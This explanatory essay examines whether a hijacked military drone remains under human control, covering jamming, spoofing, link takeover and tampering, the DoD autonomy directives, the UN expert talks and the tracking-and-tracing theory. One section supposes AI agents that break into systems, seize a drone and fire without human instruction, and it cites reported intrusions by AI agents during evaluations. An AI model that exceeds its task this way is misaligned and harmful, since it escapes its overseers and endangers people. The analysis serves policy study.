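# Hijacked military drones: whether a hacker's control counts as human control, and who answers for the strike

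## How a drone is controlled and how control can be lost

A military drone is an aircraft that flies with no crew on board. Some drones carry only cameras; armed ones also carry missiles or bombs, or are themselves flying bombs. People direct an armed drone from a distance through radio links, satellite signals and computers, and an opponent can interfere with any of these. Often the interference only brings the aircraft down or pushes it off its route, but in principle it can also let the opponent fly the aircraft and use its weapon.

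In a hypothetical strike, an air force launches an armed drone to watch a stretch of road. The authorised operator (the person whom the launching state's chain of command has appointed to direct the weapon) sits in a ground station several hundred kilometres away. An hour into the flight, an intruder (anyone who interferes with the drone without the launching state's permission) takes it over, and the authorised operator's controls stop having any effect. The intruder turns the aircraft, studies a building through its camera and fires a missile into the building, killing people inside.

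A person, not a machine, looked at that building, chose it as the target and fired, but nobody in the launching state had entrusted that person with the missile. It is debatable whether humans lost control of the weapon or one human merely lost it to another. The answer affects how much effort a state owes to securing its drones and who has to answer for the deaths.

### The chain from commander to weapon

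Control of a drone passes through several people and machines. A commander decides the mission, where the drone may fly and what it may attack, and assigns an operator. The operator watches the images the drone sends back and makes the decisions the commander has left open, which may include whether a particular vehicle or house is a target.

The operator works at a ground station, which may be a cabin with consoles for a crew of two or more if the drone is large, or a hand-held controller and a pair of goggles if it is small. This equipment turns the operator's hand movements into commands, and data from the drone into pictures and a map.

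A data link between the ground station and the aircraft carries commands out and brings pictures and flight data back. Over short distances it can be a direct radio connection; beyond the horizon the signal has to travel by satellite or some other relay. An article in The Conversation about a debate at the World Economic Forum reports that Roger Carr, chairman of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, insisted on an "umbilical cord" between human and machine. Its author pointed out that this connection could break in combat.

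The drone must also track its position. Most military drones combine satellite signals such as GPS with inertial sensors, which measure the aircraft's accelerations and turns. Inertial sensors need no outside signal, but their errors grow during the flight.

Software on board keeps the aircraft stable and flies it from point to point. It also holds instructions for whether to circle and wait, fly home, land, or carry on if the link is lost. These instructions matter because they are the last thing the launching state decided before it lost contact. According to an article in The Conversation, it was unclear what Taranis, BAE's experimental stealth drone, would do if it lost its link, or how it would respond if someone attacked it while it waited. Under the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that lost communications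 was not allowed to select and attack targets that an "authorized human operator" had not already selected. The 2023 version no longer contains that rule.

Weapon release is the last step in the chain and normally needs a separate command from the ones that steer the aircraft. The chain has to carry information back to the operator as well as orders out. An operator who has full control of the aircraft's flight but a false picture of the ground below has little control over the strike.

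### What autonomy leaves to humans

Drones differ in how much a human has to do during the attack itself. The US Department of Defense, in its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), distinguishes several kinds of system. An operator who is not on board "actively" controls a remotely operated platform. A semi-autonomous weapon system may find, track and rank possible targets, and even time the shot, but it is intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated by a person, can select and attack targets without further operator intervention. This category includes operator-supervised systems, whose operators can halt an attack but do not have to approve it. These definitions date from January 2023, and the White House, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

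Commentators more often use the shorthand of a "loop", meaning the cycle of selecting a target and attacking it. The article in The Conversation sorts familiar weapons this way:

| Arrangement | Who or what selects the target | The human's part in the attack | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | A human pilot | Starts it | Drones flown by a remote pilot |
| In the loop | The machine, under rules that humans wrote | Must confirm before it fires | Patriot anti-missile system |
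| On the loop | The machine, under rules that humans wrote | Can abort; otherwise it fires | Phalanx gun for defending ships |
| Off the loop | The weapon's own trigger | None once the weapon is in place | Land and naval mines |

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, both before and after its 2023 revision, asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not ban such weapons. "Human in the loop" is not official American policy. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from a Washington research institute, pointed out before the revision that the phrase never appears in the directive.

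People decide whether to launch an autonomous weapon, where, for how long and against what kind of target. Under *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), the working draft of a United Nations expert group in Geneva, a system counts as autonomous if it can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand. With a remotely piloted drone, a human also decides on each target at the time of the attack.

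In April 2026 the US military revised its doctrine on choosing targets, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revised text describes humans initiating actions in present practice and AI initiating them under human monitoring in future systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

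A remotely piloted drone depends on a live link, and a hijacker who gains full use of that link also gains the decision about each target. A weapon that selects its own targets may need no link during the attack, so there may be nothing to seize in flight. The more valuable target for a hijacker is then the rules and target data that its owners loaded before launch. An article in The Conversation distinguishes the "policy loop", in which someone writes the rules for whom to attack, from the "firing loop", which carries them out. An intruder can try to get into either.

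### How interference breaks the chain

Jamming overwhelms a drone's receiver with noise until the receiver can no longer fix its position, as the journalist Livingstone (2026) explains in *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO*. It can cut the data link in the same way. Jamming weakens the authorised operator's control but does not let the jammer steer, so the drone's next move depends on its onboard software.

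Spoofing replaces a signal the drone relies on, usually satellite navigation, with a stronger counterfeit that the receiver processes as genuine. The drone may then fly a path quite different from the one its operator intended. Spoofing satellite navigation does not interfere with the camera, the data link or the weapon, so an operator who still has a working link may notice that the camera pictures do not match the map. The operator cannot notice this if the drone is flying a pre-set route out of contact.

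When an intruder takes over the link, their commands reach the aircraft as though they came from the ground station. The amount of control they gain varies. Someone who can only see the drone's camera feed gains information but can't direct the aircraft. Someone who can steer it may still be unable to fire if the weapon has its own safeguards. To carry out the hypothetical strike, the intruder would need to see the feed, steer the drone and release the weapon.

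Tampering changes the drone's onboard software or its ground station. It can happen long before the flight, in a factory or during an update, and the authorised operator may see nothing wrong.

The Department of Defense's definition of a "failure" includes enemy cyber-attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing and decoys, as well as human error and coding mistakes. The department wants to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets of US military operations. If the drone in the hypothetical case were American, the strike on the building would fit that description. The department promises to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It does not promise to eliminate the risk, since a weapon that never fires would meet that standard.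 Grouping these failures together makes sense for engineers, who have to guard against both attacks and coding mistakes. It is less useful for assigning blame, because it doesn't separate failures caused by an intruder from those that weren't.

### Five outcomes

What an attack achieves matters more for the question of control than the method behind it. Five outcomes cover the ground.

1. Denial: the authorised operator loses the link, or the drone loses its navigation, and nobody else gains the use of either. The aircraft crashes, circles, returns or carries on, as its software dictates.
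2. Diversion: the drone flies to a place that nobody chose, possibly still armed. The Ukrainian strike drones that strayed into Baltic airspace in 2026 under Russian spoofing are probably the best-known recent candidates.
3. Capture: an opponent gets the aircraft on the ground intact, with its electronics, its stored data and perhaps its munitions. The launching state has lost a machine and some secrets, but the opponent has not yet attacked anyone with it.
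4. Hostile use: the intruder picks a target and the drone strikes it. The hypothetical case belongs here.
5. Hidden tampering: the authorised operator still makes every decision, but on information that the intruder has falsified. The position on the map may be wrong, or the picture may be. From the operator's chair everything looks normal.

In the strict sense, a hijack is interference that lets the intruder direct the drone. This includes hostile use and captures in which the intruder flew the aircraft down. It excludes denial and diversions that ended where they did by accident.

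The same method can lead to several of these outcomes. Spoofing may end in denial if the drone crashes, in diversion if it wanders, or in capture if it lands where the spoofer wants it. With a drone that flies to set coordinates and explodes there, spoofing can also amount to hostile use, because someone who falsifies the position precisely enough can move the explosion without touching the data link or the weapon. Whether it does depends largely on whether the spoofer chose the spot, and investigators will often have only wreckage to go on. The launching state may not know much more, because in the first minutes a jammed drone, a broken one and a stolen one can all leave the ground station with a blank screen.

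### "Meaningful human control" and the two readings of a hijack

The standard people most often apply to such weapons is "meaningful human control". The phrase entered the debate through Article 36, a British campaign group that called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in March 2012. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British government policy, argued that international law should contain a positive obligation to keep "individual attacks" under meaningful human control. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, later observed that people were using the phrase without the words "individual attacks", so it could mean control over the weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. More competing definitions have appeared since.

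The phrase reached Geneva, where states meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Expert meetings took place in 2014 and 2015, and the member states set up a standing expert group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's drafts later used "context-appropriate human judgment and control" instead, and delegates were still arguing over what that meant when Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reported on their session. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair in a United Nations (2026) transcript. On 21 November the treaty's review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument. It did not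 agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

All of this drafting is aimed at machines that decide for themselves. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. In a hijack, the input comes from humans throughout, so whether the hacker's control counts as human control is open to two readings.

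On one reading, a hijacking passes control of the drone from one person to another, and software never chooses the targets. The official definitions tend to support this reading, though nobody seems to have written them with hijacking in mind. The Department of Defense defines an "operator" as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, and does not mention permission. By that definition the hacker is an operator, and the stolen drone has not become an autonomous weapon.

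On the other reading, humans have lost the kind of control that matters. Human control matters because it links a weapon to people who are answerable for it, and the hijack broke that link. The international campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the Geneva experts that meaningful responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control. The 2012 American directive also listed "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" alongside unintended engagements as a danger for designers to guard against. The 2023 version refers instead to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system". The 2012 wording is weaker support than it looks, because the Pentagon was worried about losing its own control, and any owner would describe a theft that way.

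Hidden tampering is a problem both for the view that control requires only a human decision and for the view that the decision must also be authorised. The person who fires is human and was appointed by the chain of command, so on either view nothing has gone wrong until the missile hits the wrong house.

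## The argument that a hijack only passes control to another human

Spelled out, the view that a hijack merely swaps one human operator for another has four steps.

1. Humans have lost control of an attack only if no human decides on it.
2. In a hijack a human does decide, because the intruder picks the target and fires.
3. So a hijack moves human control from one person to another without removing it.
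4. So hijacking is a problem of security, for the engineers who protect data links, and not a problem of autonomy, for the diplomats who write rules on machines that choose their own targets.

Nobody seems to have defended all four steps in print, though several writers have made claims that support individual steps. The argument is still worth considering because its opening steps follow easily from the usual definitions of an autonomous weapon.

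### The best case for the argument

The closest support comes from *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), a chapter from the Dutch research organisation TNO. The chapter describes the armed drones that the United States flew after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which were controlled remotely and did nothing without explicit instructions. These drones raised other ethical concerns, but they were "not the systems that sparked the debate" on meaningful human control, because people made the moral decisions, such as when to release a weapon, and the machine only carried them out.

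According to van Diggelen and colleagues, meaningful human control starts to matter as a standard once AI gives a machine some freedom over its own decisions. It then requires that humans can make every moral decision (any decision that affects human values such as life or privacy) and that machines make none. A remotely piloted drone makes no moral decisions before or after a hijack. However, van Diggelen and colleagues were not writing about hijacking, and they add that people need enough time and information for their control to be meaningful.

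A standard based on responsibility also seems to count the hacker as being in control. *Meaningful human command* (2023), a chapter on instructions that commanders record before they deploy an autonomous system, describes people as in meaningful control when they are morally and legally responsible for the decisions they make with an AI. Someone who breaks into a drone, looks at a house and fires at it has acted deliberately and would readily be blamed if caught. The hacker meets this standard better than a tired operator who approves whatever the computer suggests.

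Article 36's original test gives a similar result. According to Smith's *Controlling Humans and Machines* (2016), the test requires at least adequate information, positive action and corresponding accountability for control over an individual attack. In the hypothetical strike, the hacker sees the camera picture and takes the action. Accountability is in doubt only because nobody may ever find out who the hacker was.

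Diplomats have also tended to treat hacking as a security problem. In 2019 the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons agreed on a set of non-binding principles. The one that covers hacking, quoted in *Weaponssecurity, comply or explain* (2021), a Leiden University thesis, lists it under "appropriate non-physical safeguards", in the same sentence as physical security and the risk that terrorists acquire the weapons. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, Vignard found that separate groups of experts were discussing autonomous weapons and cyber operations with almost no contact, but she advised against merging the two discussions.

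Her reason supports the transfer argument less than her advice does. Cyber operations raise problems about what counts as "territory" or an "armed attack" that physical weapons do not, so a merged discussion would bring in those problems. She also wrote that nobody can discuss the safe use of AI without discussing cyber security. The principle on hacking can be used both for and against the argument, since it appears in a list about autonomous weapons.

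### Three senses of "control"

Smith, a law professor who came to this subject from self-driving cars, points out that to control something can mean to commandeer it or merely to check it. He also distinguishes being able to control something from actually controlling it. Two road traffic treaties require drivers to be able to control their vehicles, and states amended one of them so that a driver who can override or switch off an automated system still meets that requirement. A hijacked drone calls for similar distinctions, and three senses of control matter most.

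A person controls a weapon, in the sense of steering it, when their commands determine where it goes and whether it fires. The hacker in the hypothetical strike has this kind of control. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a different paper from the 2023 chapter with almost the same title, defines meaningful human control in roughly this way, as a supervisory relationship in which a human operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene in them. The definition does not specify who must appoint the operator.

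Control can mean authority, which a person has over a weapon when the chain of command has appointed them to direct it. Van Diggelen and colleagues use this sense when they define military command and control as authority and direction by a "properly designated individual". The hacker doesn't have this authority and can't get it by hacking. The authorised operator keeps it throughout the hijack, much as the owner of a stolen car still owns the car, but can't exercise it until someone recovers the drone.

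In the sense of obedience, a weapon is under control if it obeys people with authority and nobody else. This kind of control is a property of the weapon, not of any person, and a weapon can lack it for years before anyone takes advantage. The strategist Peter W. Singer had something like this in mind when he told a conference that access to a weapon's software would let him "make it do things other than the operator wants it to do". Vice's *When the Killer Robots Arrive, They'll Get Hacked* reported the remark. Vignard asked how operators could know that an autonomous weapon out of contact was still working correctly and had not been compromised. She also noted that every weapon of a class may have the same software flaw, so a single hijack can show that hundreds of other drones were never as obedient as their owners believed.

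If "control" means steering, the first three steps of the argument hold for the hypothetical strike, because one human steered the drone before the hijack and another steered it afterwards. But the hijacker gained only steering. The people entitled to command the drone kept their authority, and the drone stopped being obedient, because it no longer took orders only from them.

The meaning of "human control" changes in the last step of the argument. The claim that a hijack leaves human control in place is about steering. The conclusion that the debate on human control need not cover hijacking follows only if steering is the only kind of control the debate was meant to protect, and nobody has argued for that. A defender could keep the meaning constant by including authority in the opening premise, but the premise would then be false, because a human can decide on an attack when nobody with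 authority has decided on it.

Whether authority belongs in the standard depends on what the standard is for. Van Diggelen and colleagues borrow a model that divides the decisions behind an attack into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war down to the attack itself. People set the strategy, plan the mission and brief the crew, and the person who fires is only the "pointy end of the spear". When a hacker takes over that person's role, the commander's limits on where the drone may fly and what it may attack no longer constrain anyone.

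Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway?* approaches the same point through a hypothetical accident. A drone asks its operator to approve a strike on a vehicle. The operator is still deciding with three seconds left, and the drone fires anyway, killing six noncombatants. The article calls it a mistake to ask only whether that operator had control. If that question is too narrow for an authorized operator, it is surely too narrow for a hijacker.

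The argument is strongest when the hijacker is another military. An enemy air force that takes over a drone may bring its own commanders, rules of engagement and lawyers, and its officers may approve the target before anyone fires. The drone would then be under a different chain of command, but many of the same kinds of checks would remain. A lone hacker brings none of them. The philosophical conditions known as tracking and tracing are partly meant to capture what a human decision alone leaves out. Tracking concerns whether a weapon responds to the right people's reasons, and tracing concerns whether some person understands what it does and answers for it.

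### The argument tested on the five outcomes

The transfer argument describes hostile use, but interference with a drone more often ends in some other way.

| Outcome | Who chooses where the drone goes | Who chooses what it attacks | Does steering pass to another human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Nobody once the link fails; the software follows earlier instructions | Nobody, or whoever set the target before launch | No |
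| Diversion | Nobody | Nobody | No |
| Capture | The intruder, if they flew it down | Nobody, since it attacks nothing | Flight may pass, but no attack follows |
| Hostile use | The intruder | The intruder | Yes |
| Hidden tampering | The operator, relying on false information | The operator and the intruder, each in part | Not clearly |

Jamming a drone's link takes away only part of the launching state's control. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish real-time control, which a person exercises as the moral problem arises, from prior control, which a person exercises beforehand. Their example is a guided torpedo, which carries out a decision people made before it left the ship. Likewise, a jammed drone follows a human decision when it flies home or continues to a target its operator selected before the link failed. The launching state has lost real-time control but kept some prior control,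 and the jammer has gained neither.

In a diversion, nobody picks the place where the drone ends up. If it explodes there, no human chose to attack that spot, so the second step of the argument doesn't apply. The drone's software didn't choose the spot either, at least not in the way an autonomous weapon chooses a target, because it was steering towards what it computed to be a different place. The spoofer may be reckless and may deserve much of the blame, but didn't decide to bomb a particular house. By the argument's own opening premise, the attack was not under human control. A defender of the argument can reply that a diversion isn't a hijack in the strict sense. That is correct, but the argument then covers far fewer cases.

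Sometimes two people each control part of the weapon. Suppose the intruder can turn the aircraft while the authorised operator still controls the release of the missile. Each can spoil the other's attack but can't carry out their own, so in Smith's terms both can check the weapon and neither can commandeer it. The transfer argument depends on only one person having control at a time, so it doesn't fit this case. Lawyers have a related difficulty deciding which party answers for a weapon that two sides partly direct.

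In hidden tampering, the authorised operator fires based on a falsified picture or position. An interview in Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?* describes a kind of "behavioral hacking" in which the attacker tricks people into doing something that damages their own system, whereas ordinary phishing tricks them into giving information away. In such cases the intruder controls the operator to some extent, without ever steering the drone.

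Under the transfer argument, such an attack is under human control, but it is hard to say which human had control. The operator intended the strike but had false information. The intruder knew the information was false but may not have known whether or when the operator would fire. Van Diggelen and colleagues would deny that the operator had meaningful control, since the operator lacked the information needed for such a decision. They warn about a "moral crumble zone", in which a person becomes the scapegoat for faults in a system's design. A deceived operator could easily be blamed for an enemy's deception as well.

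Autonomy may make the deception harder to notice. Vignard observed that learning systems sometimes make good moves that no human expected, as the Go-playing program AlphaGo did in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Operators who get used to surprises lose one sign that an intruder or a fault has changed a weapon's behaviour.

### Stolen rifles and nuclear weapons

Suppose a thief takes a soldier's rifle and shoots somebody. The army has lost control of the rifle, but a human was in control of it when it fired. Nobody would think that rules on autonomous weapons were relevant to the shooting. This is the best comparison available to a defender of the transfer argument, because it shows that people can describe a theft without supposing that humans in general have lost control.

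The comparison with a stolen rifle is weaker on obedience. An ordinary rifle fires for whoever pulls the trigger, so it has no obedience to lose, and soldiers make up for that by keeping hold of it. They can't keep hold of a drone several hundred kilometres away, so the launching state relies on the drone to reject other people's commands. People would rely on a rifle in the same way only if it had one of the smart locks that Smith mentions. A hijack can also affect more weapons at once, because a shared software flaw may let a hacker take over every drone of the same type, while a thief has to take rifles one by one.

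Few people would be reassured to hear that a stolen nuclear warhead remained under human control. People who think about nuclear weapons have long used "control" to include authority. The political scientist Peter Feaver, who studied civilian control of the American arsenal, distinguished two kinds of control that together amount to obedience, and his terms suit drones well. Positive control is assurance that a weapon will work when the proper authorities order it to, and negative control is assurance that it will not work when they have not.

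Feaver's terms classify the five outcomes better than the transfer argument does. A jammed drone that can no longer attack on command is a failure of positive control. When an intruder captures a drone but cannot fire its missile, the launching state has lost positive control but kept the most important part of negative control. Hostile use is a failure of both. The terms don't fully cover the case of the deceived operator, though. An authorised person gave an order and the weapon carried it out, so formally neither kind of control failed, yet the missile hit something that nobody with authority meant to hit.

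The two kinds of control conflict. Smith quotes the nuclear specialist Jeffrey Lewis, who said that in the early Cold War the US Air Force, particularly Strategic Air Command, generally resisted technical safeguards for fear that they would make the weapons harder to use in a war. According to one story, Strategic Air Command set the launch code for its missiles to eight zeros, though the Air Force has denied it and Smith treats it cautiously. Armed drones present a less dramatic version of the same choice. The more proof of identity a drone requires before it fires, the more often it will reject a genuine order when the link is poor.

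Nuclear weapons are a limited comparison, because much of the intuition about them comes from the scale of the possible disaster. A small drone with a grenade is closer to the rifle. The distinction between a weapon that some human directs and one that only the right humans can direct still applies to the drone, because it doesn't depend on the size of the explosion.

### When the intruder is an AI agent

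The second step of the argument relies on the intruder being human. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in the summer of 2026 that their AI agents, programs that take many actions on their own to pursue a goal, had broken into outside organisations' systems during security evaluations. If such an agent took over the drone in the hypothetical strike, chose the building and fired, no human would have decided on the attack, so by the argument's own opening premise humans would have lost control.

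People might still be behind the agent, but how much they decided could vary widely. If someone told the agent to seize the drone and hit one particular building, the case resembles the guided torpedo, and a human made the decision in advance. If someone told it to seize any drone it could and attack military vehicles, the case is closer to another of van Diggelen and colleagues' examples, a naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain kind of ship. They admit that the boundary between carrying out a decision and making one cannot be clearly defined here. If someone asked the agent only to test a network and it went on to fire a missile, nobody decided on the attack.

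The drone would be the same, and the strike would kill the same people in the building, whether the hijacker was a person or an AI agent. Whether the drone forms part of an autonomous weapon system depends on which of them controls it, and the launching state may be unable to tell, because the two hijacks could look identical from the ground station.

That is a problem for the transfer argument, which starts by distinguishing a human hijacker from an AI hijacker. The distinction is real, since only the human can answer for the strike. But the launching state has the same reason to prevent both hijackings, and it would have lost the same things in both. Whether humans still controlled the attack does not settle whether the launching state kept control of its weapon, but the argument's four steps assume that it does.

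Existing rules may not fit an agent of this kind. Vignard noted that the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons did not apply to autonomous systems for cyberspace operations. People familiar with its drafting said these systems were excluded to avoid delay, not as a matter of principle. A working definition of autonomous weapons from the International Committee of the Red Cross did not automatically exclude them. An agent that starts in a computer network and ends by firing a missile would cross from the rules for cyber operations into the rules for weapons.

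### Whether security and autonomy come apart

Even if a hijack did leave human control intact, the last step of the argument would still depend on security and autonomy being separate problems, and militaries don't treat them that way. Van Diggelen and colleagues list enemy interference with radio signals among the reasons armed forces want machines that can act without a remote operator. The writer Joshua Foust argued that remotely piloted drones should be made fully autonomous because their communications links left them so open to hacking. *A meme is born*, a post from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), rejected his argument as wrong in a number of ways and complained that the idea was spreading.

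The philosopher Michał Klincewicz has argued almost the reverse. Klincewicz (2015), *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, starts from the roboticist Ronald Arkin's proposal for an "ethical governor", software that would check each attack against the laws of war and the rules for the mission. The software would have to work out which facts matter in a given situation, which is notoriously hard for a computer. Klincewicz illustrates the difficulty with a story from Daniel Dennett. A robot has to fetch a battery from a room that also contains a bomb, and it pulls out a wagon that holds both. Engineers then build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off while this robot is still deducing that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls.

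Software that could do better on a battlefield would have to be enormously complex, and complex software tends to have more bugs that hackers can exploit. So the features that would let a machine act ethically on its own would also make it easier to hijack. In 2012, the Pentagon demanded that autonomous weapons be robust enough to avoid attacking the wrong things and that they resist tampering. Klincewicz concluded that these two demands inevitably conflict.

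"Inevitably" seems too strong. An autonomous weapon that needs no link during the attack lacks the link that Foust worried about, and Klincewicz's reasoning gives no way to weigh its additional bugs against its reduced exposure. The disagreement is partly empirical and depends on the particular machines. But both men accept that the amount of autonomy in a weapon affects how an intruder might take it over, which is enough to undermine the division of labour in the last step.

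### Whether to call every theft a loss of human control

A defender might give up that division and still object to the opposite view. If a stolen weapon is out of human control, then every weapon is in danger of escaping human control, because any weapon could be stolen. Before the 2017 expert meeting in Geneva, the chairman asked whether designers could make autonomous machines foolproof against hacking, and Vignard wrote that industry experts' answer appeared to be a clear no. A treaty that banned weapons liable to escape human control would then ban every weapon with a data link or, more probably, would not ban any weapons.

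The wider usage would also make it less clear what the rules are meant to limit. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that militaries already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. The committee worries that armed forces are loosening the constraints on where and against what they use such weapons. A hacker who steals a piloted drone is not part of that trend. A government that wanted to avoid limits on its autonomous weapons might welcome the confusion, because it could respond to questions about how they pick targets by giving assurances about encryption.

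The objection is right that "humans lost control of the drone" misdescribes the hypothetical strike, because it suggests a machine acting by itself. But a standard that any human's decision can satisfy is too loose. It would count an armed drone that anyone could take over as under human control, so a military could meet the standard with a weapon it had made no effort to secure.

Smith also worried that broad praise for human control would make it harder to argue for technology that restricts what humans can do with weapons, such as a lock or a system that will not fire on a hospital. A safeguard against hijacking is also a restriction of this kind, because the hijacker is a human and the safeguard reduces his power over the weapon. A rule that valued human decisions regardless of who made them would give a state no reason to install the safeguard.

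The simplest remedy is to specify whose control is at issue. "The launching state lost control of its drone" is true, to some degree, of all five outcomes and leaves open whether a person or a machine took over. "No human decided on this attack" is true of the AI agent that fires without instructions and of the diverted drone that explodes wherever it lands, but not of the hypothetical strike.

Another remedy would be to speak of human command instead of human control, as the 2026 paper *Meaningful Human Command* proposes. Command implies authority, so a hacker could never have it. But the proposal is meant to ease the tension between the benefits of autonomy and people's reluctance to give up control. It would therefore accept weapons under less direct supervision than many campaigners want. A state that adopted the term to exclude hijackers might also end up allowing machines that choose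 their own targets.

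## What accounts of meaningful human control say about a hijacked drone

Definitions of meaningful human control tend to share four features, according to *Meaningful Human Command*. The operator has enough training and information to make informed decisions, and can step in in time to affect the outcome. The designers have tested the weapon thoroughly enough to predict how it will behave. Somebody is accountable at every stage of the weapon's life, from design to scrapping.

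None of the features on this list concerns who appointed the operator. A well-prepared hacker could have the training, the information and the means to step in. Whether that hacker has meaningful control of a stolen drone depends on why these features matter, and the main accounts differ on this.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most detailed philosophical account. It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it could respond to reasons and was their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a good reason to run outside and help a stranger but be unable to do it. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons perfectly well, but through a process that belongs to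 somebody else.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people decide and act, and they turn the theory into two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices and layers of software lie between the human and the effect.
- **Tracing.** At least one human involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must understand two things, or be in a position to understand them. One is what the system can do and what effects it may have. The other is that people may legitimately blame or praise that human for those effects.

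A weapon must meet both conditions to be under meaningful human control, but they are not meant to be sufficient, so a weapon that meets both might still fall short for some other reason.

They explain tracking using Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which relies on what would have happened if things had been different. For example, a system tracks the facts about a target if it would have registered children there if there had been any, and not otherwise. It tracks a person's reasons if its behaviour would have changed when those reasons changed. In the hypothetical strike, the drone tracks the hacker's reasons very well. It would have flown on if the hacker had decided to spare the building, but its missile would still have hit the building if the commander had declared it off limits.

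The drone tracked the hacker's reasons perfectly and the commander's not at all, so whether it was under meaningful human control depends on whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that their definition "does not specify who are the agents whose reasons should be tracked", except that they must be human. They left this open on purpose, because a weapon may be under meaningful human control without following its operator in every situation, provided it follows the relevant reasons of someone else in the chain, such as a designer or a legislator.

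The hacker's bad purpose also does not settle whether the drone is under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. They conclude that the weapon meets both conditions for meaningful human control, and that the commander is culpable for that reason.

Other passages weigh against treating the hacker's control as meaningful human control. Their summary of tracking refers to the humans "designing and deploying" the system, and the hacker did neither. They also write that whether someone can legitimately be seen as in control depends partly on that person's position in a recognised social or legal system of duties. A hacker has no such position in the launching state's system. A hacker who is an enemy officer has one in the enemy's system, but it isn't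 clear whether that would be enough.

They compare a weapon that fails tracing to a brainwashed person, whose behaviour responds to "*someone's* reasons, but not to the agent's reasons". Applied to a hijacked drone, the comparison excludes the hacker only if the drone is still an extension of the launching state. If it has become an extension of the hacker, it is responding to the right agent. The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because it assumes an answer to whose drone it is for these purposes.

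Later writers in this tradition have not settled whose reasons count. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, a paper on self-driving cars, describes tracking as responsiveness to the reasons of a system's "designated controller(s)". Nobody designated the hacker, so this wording would exclude them. But the same passage also refers to the system's controllers without that qualifier, which suggests that "designated" was not chosen with intruders in mind. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, describes determining whose reasons a system should track, and which ones, as a primary challenge.

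Kozlovski also explains that a "system" in this theory includes both a machine and the people and institutions around it. That offers another way to exclude the hacker. The system to assess would be the drone together with its crew, commander and rules of engagement, and that system stopped responding to the people in it when the hacker took over.

A stronger argument comes from an example that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use for a different purpose. A program had learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, apparently without mistakes, but it was responding to snow, because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

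Similarly, a poorly secured drone seems to follow the authorised operator but actually follows whoever controls the link. A drone that lacks obedience in this way was never tracking the right person's reasons, even before the hijack.

A drone could therefore fail the tracking condition even if nobody ever hijacks it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not draw this conclusion, and it has limits because they accept that people may need to set a reasonable threshold for how reliably a system responds. A drone might pass if only a very capable intelligence service could take it over, but it would fail if a hobbyist could.

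The hacker probably meets the tracing condition too. They operate the drone, know roughly what a missile does to a building, and know that other people would condemn the attack. Their expectation of anonymity doesn't matter, because the condition is about what a person understands, not whether they get caught. The case is weakest on technical understanding, because someone who has just learned to steer an unfamiliar aircraft may not know how far the blast will reach.

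Tracing requires more of the launching state. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, it requires people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, as well as providing a way to find somebody to blame afterwards. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, of what a general would have to consider before deploying autonomous drones. One item is whether enemy forces could tamper with the drones or take control of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can assess everything on the list in practice.

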